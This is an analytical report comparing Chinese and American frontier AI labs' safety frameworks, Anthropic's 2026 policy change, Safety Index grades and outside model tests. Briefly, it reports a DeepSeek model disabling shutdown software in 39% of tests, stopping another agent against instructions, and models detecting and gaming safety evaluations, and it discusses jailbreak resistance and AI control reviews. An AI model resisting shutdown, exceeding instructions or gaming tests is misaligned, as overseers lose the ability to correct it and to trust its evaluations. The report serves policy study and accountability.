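China has a document with thresholds for catastrophe, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI published in July 2025. The framework covers four kinds of risk, according to its AI45Lab website: misuse by malicious people, loss of control, accidents, and harm to society from the widespread use of AI.

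The framework has two thresholds for each danger. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches it should add protections and oversight before continuing. A "red line" marks unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or release. In biology, for instance, a model crosses one red line if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. The recommended tests include WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research. Developers should also predict a model's abilities before training it and keep monitoring it after release.

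The laboratory has applied these ideas to existing models twice. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the red and yellow lines to sort models into zones of risk. Version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) covers newer models and benchmarks, and the website describes it as an incremental update. The tests now cover seven subjects, including self-replication, AI research outside human control, and "scheming", which includes deliberately doing badly on a test.

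On paper, the Shanghai framework is as complete as most Western ones, but it was offered as an example for other developers, whereas Anthropic wrote its policy for its own models. A year later, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had not published any framework.

### The texts side by side

The table below compares what the texts contain, not how well companies follow them.

| Text | Danger | Threshold | Test | Safeguard | Condition for stopping | Who decides |
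|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul pledge | Company chooses | Required | Required | Required | Yes | Company chooses |
| AI Industry Alliance pledge | In general terms | Vague "baselines" | Yes | In general terms | No | A safety leader, with no stated power to halt |
| Shanghai framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible past a red line | Company that adopts it |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Not fixed in advance | Yes | Only in some competitive situations | Chief executive and scaling officer |
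| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weakened | Company leadership |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weakened | Unclear |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weakened | Company leadership |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Partial | Not binding | No | Unclear |

The American frameworks are similar in the first four columns and weakest in the last two. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the company's leaders can override the group. Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, but the Future of Life Institute could not tell which body there could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's latest framework has more detail on how the company identifies threats and includes provisions on loss of control.

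xAI has thresholds but no procedure that connects crossing one to a decision about release, and it has published no data on whether its models can do AI research. In practice its framework may restrain it no more than the Chinese alliance's pledge restrains DeepSeek.

### Acknowledged but not yet adopted

Many Chinese companies knew about these methods before they used them. In 2025, Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents in their original languages. They found that American laboratories defined dangerous abilities in their frameworks and tested for them, while Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice but had not systematically adopted it. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues cite this finding to argue that Chinese regulators should require frameworks and tests for catastrophic risk.

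The gap in testing has since narrowed. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and skill at cyberattacks, though it did not publish the results. Tencent's long report on Hy4 in the autumn of 2026 went further. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot AI had restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks.

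Written promises have changed less. None of these steps commits a company to do the same for its next model, or to stop if a test goes badly. That fits Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which concludes from what Chinese contacts said that China's frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance, not as a research priority of their own. A company with that attitude has little reason to promise more than the authorities require, even if it is willing to run the tests.

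### Anthropic's February 2026 change

Western promises are easier to find than Chinese ones, but they have not always lasted. Until early 2026, Anthropic had the strictest-sounding pledge in the industry. The May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under that policy, the company would pause if it could not build adequate protections before its models reached the next level of danger.

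On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with two lists. One contains the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do. The other contains what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following that second list on its own.

It gave three main reasons:

- Thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, as with biological weapons, so reaching one did not persuade other companies or governments to act.
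- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the higher requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the think tank RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The argument behind these was that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

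In the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and it still has to catch up with them. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, where a unilateral pause would set Anthropic back most and, judging by its own argument, do the least good.

METR's policy director told *TIME* that the change was further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI, and worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such pledges worthless. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained of a "moving goalpost".

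The charge of a broken promise is partly right. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it made the revision openly. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared, having to pause while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen, so it never faced the choice the pledge was meant for. But a promise gives outsiders little protection if a company withdraws it because keeping it might put the company at a disadvantage. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which makes no exception for what competitors do, although the Seoul text does allow companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons.

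The old pledge had some effect. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to develop better classifiers, and the company switched on the ASL-3 protections without proof that the pledge required them. It describes the cost of those protections as reasonable. Anthropic dropped the pledge before keeping it had meant a large loss, so it is unknown whether the company would have kept it in that case.

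Some of Anthropic's rules became stricter in 2026. The Risk Reports are new, and since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of them. Other changes are harder to classify. In the February text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reached the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, the model has to be able to stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists in the world, but damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough. The threshold now requires more ability but less potential harm, so whether it is stricter depends on the model.

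The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some by adding conditions about competitors. Later in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing down, on the condition that companies in several countries, including China, stopped together under terms everyone could verify.

### How well companies have kept their promises

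Twelve of the twenty Seoul signers had published frameworks by the end of 2025. Counting published frameworks is the simplest way to measure whether the signers kept their promises, but the count doesn't reflect how thorough each framework is.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index also measures quality. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a questionnaire that five companies answered. Zhipu (listed as Z.ai) was the only Chinese company to reply. One of the experts was Zeng Yi, who had warned about superintelligence in 2023. To grade frameworks, the panel looked at how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and assigns responsibility for them.

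| Company | Signed at Seoul | Full framework by June 2026 | Grade for framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |

Signing alone made no visible difference to a company's grade. Z.ai and Mistral signed at Seoul without publishing a full framework, and they received the same two grades as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed. Publishing a framework didn't guarantee a good grade either. xAI published one, and its grade was only slightly higher than Z.ai's.

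These grades are the informed opinions of reviewers who chose their own weights, and the institute publishes only the averages. Like other judgments based on disclosure, they may undervalue what Chinese companies report only to their regulator. The panel did give Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for China's regulations, which the institute cites as the main reason for the two companies' ratings.

Companies rarely publish accounts of their own failures, but Anthropic (2026) keeps one on the page where it records changes to its policy. In October 2024 it listed four ways in which it had fallen short in the first year:

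- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some tests of how well a model works on its own without updating the policy, which arguably required it to.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability.
- Tests in one area were not designed to show that the model was still a safe distance from the threshold, as the policy required.

The company judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous, which is plausible. It then relaxed two of the rules it had missed, extending the deadline for new tests from three months to six and replacing the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement. Both changes had technical justifications, but a company that writes and interprets its own rules, and judges whether it has followed them, can always return to compliance by changing them. Anthropic's current policy calls for an outside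 review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its procedures.

### What a commitment reveals

An if-then framework is a poor guide to what its signatories believe about risk. Karnofsky recommended the if-then form partly because people can agree on what to do if a model becomes dangerous without agreeing on whether that is likely to happen soon. A chief executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and one who puts it near zero could sign the same document, and the second might sign more readily because they never expect to have to carry out its commitments.

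Mistral signed the safety commitments at Seoul, but the Future of Life Institute finds that its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. By contrast, Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, talks openly about the risks of self-improving AI, but the company has not published a safety framework.

Imitation explains many of these promises. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within a few months, as Anthropic had hoped, and Chinese companies then signed a pledge that borrowed wording from the Seoul commitments. It is therefore risky to count the twelve frameworks as independent signs of concern.

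Companies also write safety frameworks for regulators. The institute notes that American companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* appears to have the same purpose, since it sets risk tiers for the four dangers in the European Union's code of practice for AI companies: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which it wrote for its own purposes, has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

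Chinese companies have at least as much reason to think about regulators. The AI Industry Alliance's recommendations and joint pledge, from 2019 and 2020, became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs the alliance's texts shows cooperation and may help shape the rules it will later have to obey. The alliance also helps CAICT recruit companies for safety tests, according to ChinAI. Customers may matter too, particularly for a company like Zhipu that sells mainly to other businesses, but there is little direct evidence of that.

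A company shows its beliefs most clearly when it makes a burdensome promise that no one else has made or asked for. Anthropic's 2023 policy fits that description better than any later framework, because Anthropic had no rival's policy to copy and no law to satisfy. Its retreat from the policy in 2026 is not good evidence that its belief in catastrophic risk faded, since Amodei's public warnings were at least as strong that September. The company attributed the retreat to a change in its estimate of what rivals and governments would do.

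In China, the clearest sign of belief in catastrophic risk is the Shanghai framework, which sets red lines for loss of control that no regulator had demanded. It copies the part of the Western texts that the industry pledge left out. But it comes from a research institute, which has less to lose from a delayed release than DeepSeek or Alibaba does.

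## What laboratories can be shown to do about safety

Outsiders can check a laboratory's safety practice only by counting the test results it publishes, asking experts to grade it, looking for the money and people it devotes to safety, or testing its models themselves. Chinese laboratories look much less careful than the leading American ones in published test results and expert grades. The gap is less consistent in outside tests, and hardly any information is available to compare money and people.

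### Published test results

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun). It looked for published safety results that it could match to a particular model. China Economic Review gives the following breakdown of the releases.

| Public evidence | Releases | Share |
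|---|---|---|
| Matching result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Matching result, but not by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no matching result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

A test can affect the decision to release a model only if someone runs it before the release. Of the 31 matching results, 22 were not public when the model was released, although a company may have known its results for weeks before publishing them.

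The 3.6% figure depends heavily on what counts as a release. The nine companies averaged about 95 models each, or roughly one every three weeks, so many were probably small or specialised versions of others. A company that published a full safety report on its most capable model and nothing on nineteen smaller versions would score 5%, even if the smaller ones posed no serious danger. The count also starts in 2021, before any laboratory had a frontier safety framework, and ends before most of the changes Chinese companies made in the autumn of 2026.

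China Economic Review gives no figures for individual companies. One or two companies could account for all 31 results, in which case the total would be weak evidence about the typical Chinese laboratory.

The comparison is also incomplete, because no one has made a Western count in the same way. American laboratories would probably do much better on their flagship models, but the result for all releases is harder to guess because Google and Meta have also released many small open-weight models.

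The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index includes a "Risk Assessment" grade, which covers only flagship models and is based on tests that companies have carried out rather than promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all got an F. Because the grades cover only flagship models, the large number of minor Chinese releases cannot explain the whole gap between Chinese companies and the others. However, these grades also depend mainly on what companies publish.

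A count of published results also does not distinguish thorough testing from superficial testing. Tencent's 81-page report on Hy4 would count once, and so would a single benchmark score. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records differences in which dangers each company tested for, which benchmarks it used, and whether the final tests covered the version of the model it released. Some entries on that last point are marked only "Not Mentioned". Anthropic published numerical results on CyberGym, a test of hacking ability, but its policy at the time set no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so readers could not tell what score would have led it to delay the model.

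A laboratory can be open about other matters without being open about danger. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek has explained some of its choices about training data in unusual detail. For example, it acknowledged that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and said that it had not deliberately added synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pre-training. This information helps researchers understand the model, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek checked the model for dangerous abilities.

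### Tests that nobody published

Some of the 813 models without a safety disclosure had probably been through private tests like those DeepSeek has reportedly run. Companies had also filed 346 generative AI services with the Chinese internet regulator by April 2025, according to Compliance Week.

The government institute CAICT also runs its own tests. Of the 15 models it assessed in July 2025, nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated one model a "controllable" risk, three a low risk and nine a medium risk. The other two presumably did worse. Most of CAICT's results are anonymous, so a company can do badly without its customers finding out.

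A missing safety report is stronger evidence that a company did not test its models if companies that test usually publish the results. Suppose that half of all developers test for dangerous abilities. If 80% of those who test publish their results, a developer that publishes nothing has only a 17% chance of having tested. If only 10% publish, the chance is 47%, barely below the original 50%. These figures are hypothetical, but American laboratories do seem to publish more often than Chinese ones. If so, a missing report is stronger evidence that a laboratory did not test when the laboratory is American than when it is Chinese.

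Tests that companies ran privately may not have covered catastrophic risk. Asia Society found that Chinese authorities still focus mainly on information security and on what AI systems say. A company that tests only what its regulators require could examine its model's political answers thoroughly without learning much about whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

CAICT's tests of AI agents in the second quarter of 2026 fit that worry. According to ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, the institute found that the agents' content was generally under control, apart from some made-up facts, but that the agents often behaved harmfully in other ways. Companies may have worked hardest on the problems that regulators check. An agent's actions may also be harder to control than its words, in which case Western agents would show the same pattern.

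Even a good test is less useful if it is unpublished, because other researchers cannot find mistakes in its methods and customers cannot consider its results when choosing a model. But a private test can still lead a company to fix or delay a dangerous model, so ignoring private tests would underestimate what some laboratories do.

### What the AI Safety Index rewards

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its reviewers grade the companies in the areas they know best, against a fixed standard rather than against each other. The institute averages the grades within each area, then averages the six area scores to get an overall score. A score of 4.0 is an A and anything below 0.7 is an F.

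| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | F | D− | D |
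| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | D− |

The grades for safety frameworks, the sixth area, follow much the same order.

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of about one letter grade. The gap within the United States is larger, with Anthropic two full grades above xAI. The letter grades also exaggerate the difference between xAI's F and Z.ai's D−, since xAI missed a D− by only 0.05.

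The rankings can change quickly. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The summer edition was the first for which xAI did not answer the institute's questionnaire, so some of its fall may reflect missing information rather than worse practice. However, the panel also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

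Companies gain most from putting things in writing. The institute says it relies mainly on public information, has to assume official reports are truthful, and often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also cannot judge how well laboratories protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. That is a serious omission in assessing catastrophic risk, since a thief who copied a closed model could remove its safeguards.

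Five of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary cooperation, such as taking part in a reporting scheme run by the G7 group of wealthy democracies, signing the European Union's code of practice, and answering the institute's own questionnaire. A Chinese company whose customers are mostly in China has little reason to join the first two. Staying out will lower its grade even if it runs the same tests as a company that joins.

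The "Current Harms" area depends less on what companies choose to publish, because it includes models' scores on four outside sets of safety benchmarks. It also covers user privacy, protections against the removal of safeguards, safety incidents and military use. The gap between the national averages almost disappears in this area. The averages below are approximate because they convert each published letter grade back into a number.

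| Area | Five American companies | Three Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Governance | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 |

This suggests that the Chinese laboratories' low overall grades come largely from missing documents and procedures, and that their models behave better than those grades imply. The institute calls Alibaba's benchmark performance stronger than expected. But Meta and xAI lower the American average, and the three leading American laboratories still score 2.2 in this area. Several American companies also lost credit over military work, which has little to do with how their models behave in a test.

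Bias towards publication in English is harder to establish. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by Western customs, and one reviewer, Zeng Yi, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Chinese companies may still lose some credit because of language, but publishing in English is not enough to earn a good grade, since Mistral and xAI, which have no language barrier with the reviewers, both failed.

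The index also does not grade several important Chinese laboratories, including Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, which made the highest-scoring Chinese model in the October capability ranking. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect Tencent's Hy4 report or Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3.

### Money, staff and computing power

There are no comparable public figures for how much money and computing power frontier laboratories devote to safety, or how many people work on it. The scientists who asked developers in 2023 to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety therefore cannot check whether any company does so.

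*The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) describes Z.ai as making a "billion-dollar interpretability bet". Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its answers, and it could help researchers notice if a model were hiding its goals. A billion dollars would be a surprising amount for a company graded D− for safety, but the "bet" could mean money already spent, a plan for several years, or the value of a whole line of business. Without a comparable figure for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, the claim also does not show which laboratory spends more.

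A published budget would also be hard to interpret unless it separated different kinds of safety work. Content moderation stops a model from producing insults or forbidden political opinions. Robustness work keeps a model reliable when its input is unusual or hostile. Neither is mainly meant to prevent catastrophe, but the methods overlap, since the same training can teach a model to refuse both to write insults and to explain how to make nerve gas. Because *anquan* can refer to any of this work, ByteDance's new safety department could consist mostly of content moderators or have none at all.

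Job advertisements offer some indirect evidence about staff. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* uses advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba to infer what the companies hope to build and what holds them back. Epoch AI has studied Western laboratories in the same way. Comparing the share of advertisements for work on catastrophic risk would be a reasonable test of where each country's laboratories are expanding, but it would miss existing staff and people who do safety research under another title.

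Several of Asia Society's Chinese contacts said that American export controls can make AI less safe by leaving laboratories with fewer resources for testing. The claim is plausible, since Chinese engineers also have to spend time adapting their models to domestic chips. But people who want the controls lifted have a reason to make it, and nine companies released 857 models despite the shortage of computing power. A company that can train a model usually has enough computing power to run at least some tests on it.

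Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that taking safety seriously would affect the American lead too little to matter. If safety work slows American laboratories that little, a lack of chips is a weak excuse for Chinese ones to neglect it. The argument may not fully apply to Chinese laboratories, because a laboratory that is short of chips gives up more by using some of them for tests.

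Research papers are the easiest investment to count, but there is no complete count of work on catastrophic risk by laboratory and country. The Future of Life Institute's grade for existential safety covers each company's published safety research, strategy, monitoring of its own models and support for outside researchers. All three Chinese companies got an F, and so did Meta, xAI and Mistral. Because the grade combines all four factors, it doesn't measure how much research each company did.

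Counting papers by company would in any case miss important Chinese work. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is not in the index, tested about 20 Chinese and Western models for its risk framework and wrote up the results in roughly 100 pages. Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us* finds the study similar to Western work in its concerns and results. China therefore has people who know how to test for extreme risks, but it is much less clear whether the companies that release the models use these methods.

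### How the models behave in outside tests

Anyone with access to a model can test it, even if its developer publishes nothing. The results are better evidence about the finished product than about the care that went into it, but they are a useful check on grades based on paperwork.

Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, measured how often models resisted "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around their safeguards. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports the scores. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are better evidence of how much models can vary than of which company is ahead now.

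| Model | Developer's country | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | United States | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | China | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | United States | 97% |
| DeepSeek | China | 87% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | China | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | China | 42% |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | China | 32% |

The five Chinese models average 69%, but none scored close to that. One matched Claude, and two did much worse than the rest. Alibaba's two Qwen models are 52 points apart, so even the company that made a model is a poor predictor of how well it resists.

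In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of how DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash behaves as an agent. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 systems in several areas, including scenarios involving blackmail. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

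The drop from 39% to 2% is encouraging because it means a clear instruction usually works, but it also means safety depends on the user remembering to give one. In a separate long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with it.

Fangcun's results show weaknesses in a Chinese model, but the published findings compare it only with earlier DeepSeek systems, so they do not show that it is more dangerous than an American one. Their publication does show that a Chinese group can release unflattering findings about one of the country's best-known AI companies. Fangcun received no funding from DeepSeek and used only the access available to any paying customer.

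Two new projects may soon allow broader comparisons. One is an index that Artificial Analysis introduced on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). It measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Both matter because a model that refused every request would be safe but useless. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether models still refuse when users try common jailbreaks. However, it measures protection against misuse, and a model that refuses every harmful request might still resist being switched off.

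The other project tracks how models behave as autonomous agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences between leading models, with open-weight models doing worst.

That result makes national comparisons difficult. The leading Chinese models are mostly open and the leading American ones mostly closed, so an apparent difference between the countries may really be a difference between open and closed releases. The developer of a closed model can also run filters around it, which people who download an open model don't get. Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the service that provides it. A fairer test of national differences would compare Chinese open-weight models with American open-weight models of similar ability, without outside filters.

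Models may also behave better when they detect a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never detecting evaluations to detecting them nearly as often as American models. In one case, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro described the scenario as probably fictional. Fangcun warned that V4.1 Flash also often seemed to detect tests.

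Some of the improvement that Fangcun found could therefore come from better recognition of tests. The effect on the 39% figure is harder to predict. A model that detects signs of a test might behave especially well, in which case it would disable shutdown software more often in normal use. It might also take more risks than usual because a test has no real consequences. Models in both countries have become better at recognizing tests, which makes all test scores less reliable but is no longer a reason to trust the scores of Chinese models more than those of American ones.

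### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic discloses more than most of its competitors, but even its evidence has not satisfied outside reviewers. Its August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The report covers models that pursue goals their developers did not intend ("misalignment"), AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

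In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

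A model that is safe because it can't do much harm will become less safe as its abilities improve, unless its safeguards improve too. Similarly, a Chinese laboratory whose models are several months behind the frontier may pose less danger today without having taken any more care.

The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders often worry that Chinese laboratories do more than they disclose, but in this case an American laboratory's disclosures made its safeguards look better than they were. That is a problem for any index that has to rely on published documents.

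Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they saw only the report, not the systems behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers say they made small edits after hearing from the company but changed none of their conclusions.

A second, more thorough review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR the private version of the report and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say whether it had and whether the missing material affected the findings. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning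 threshold for automated research. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less basis for that disagreement.

These reviews show how much the evidence from the two countries differs. METR has also had inside access to other American companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally and the risk that these agents could start operating without permission. No Chinese company took part, and neither did xAI or Mistral. The nearest Chinese equivalent is the assessment DeepSeek commissioned of whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Fangcun was freer than METR to publish what it wanted about DeepSeek, but it had only the access that any customer has.

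Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. After that date, having an auditor will be weaker evidence of an American laboratory's own caution, because the choice may no longer be voluntary. Details of what the auditor can see, and whether it can publish its findings without the company's permission, will be more informative.

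## Whether beliefs and practice vary together

To get from worried researchers to careful laboratories, five things have to be true:

1. Researchers in one country think catastrophe is more likely than researchers elsewhere do.
2. They hold that belief firmly enough to act on it.
3. The belief reaches the people who decide what a laboratory does.
4. Those people can act on it.
5. Their action shows in the practices that outsiders measure.

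Even if each link in a chain like this had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the whole chain would hold only about a third of the time. If a link failed, the more worried country could still have the more careful laboratories, perhaps because its laws were stricter, but worry would not be the reason.

Surveys give little support to the first two links. They contain little information about China in particular, and many respondents' estimates were probably too casual to affect their work. The other links depend on what happens inside companies, and a good deal of evidence about that emerged in 2026.

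### Between countries

The belief figures below group researchers by where they took their first degree. The practice figures group companies by home country.

| | Asia (beliefs), China (practice) | North America (beliefs), United States (practice) | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5%, with other regions |
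| Average AI Safety Index score (4.0 is an A) | 0.74 | 1.78 | 0.33 (Mistral only) |
| Seoul signers with a safety framework by December 2025 | 0 of 3 | 9 of 11 | 0 of 1 |

On the extinction question the association is negative, because the region with the more worried researchers has laboratories that score lower than the American ones. For China and the United States alone, the correlation between the extinction medians and the index scores is exactly −1, but this is not evidence of a relationship, because a straight line runs through any two points. Adding Europe weakens the correlation to about −0.24, because Europeans gave the same median as North Americans while Mistral scored far below the American average. With only three points, a correlation must be above 0.997 or below −0.997 to be statistically significant by the usual test.

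Answers to the question about "extremely bad" outcomes show no association with safety practice. The median answer was 5% in every group, although practice varies a great deal.

Other measures also do not support the inference that beliefs and practice vary together. The difference in practice nearly disappears in the index's grades for current harms. In 2019, Chinese graduates rated safe and aligned AI higher than American graduates did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the two varied together.

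These figures can't refute the inference either, because if an Asian graduate works for an American laboratory, the table counts that person's answers as Asian belief and their work as American practice.

### How national averages can mislead

Even perfect national averages could give the wrong answer. The table below describes six invented laboratories in two invented countries.

| Laboratory | Staff's average estimate of catastrophic risk | Safety tests per model |
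|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4% | 6 |
| A2 | 6% | 8 |
| A3 | 8% | 10 |
| Country A average | 6% | 8 |
| B1 | 9% | 1 |
| B2 | 11% | 3 |
| B3 | 13% | 5 |
| Country B average | 11% | 3 |

Within each country, a laboratory whose staff put the risk one percentage point higher runs one more test. The pattern reverses between countries. Country B's average belief is five points higher than country A's, but its laboratories run five fewer tests. Pooling all six laboratories without regard to country also gives a negative slope, of about 0.4 tests per point.

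All of these calculations are correct. In country A, the number of tests is the belief figure plus two, and in country B it is the belief figure minus eight. At any given level of worry, a laboratory in A runs ten more tests than one in B, perhaps because a law in country A requires them. Concluding from the national averages that worry makes laboratories careless would be an ecological fallacy. If worry does cause testing within each country, a government that acted on that conclusion by reassuring researchers in country B would reduce testing there even further.

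The real figures for China and the United States could hide a pattern like this one.

### Staff and leaders at the American laboratories

A letter from July 2026 is a rough substitute for a survey of beliefs at each laboratory, which nobody has published. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading American companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list of 1,134 signers on the day it appeared and counted them by employer.

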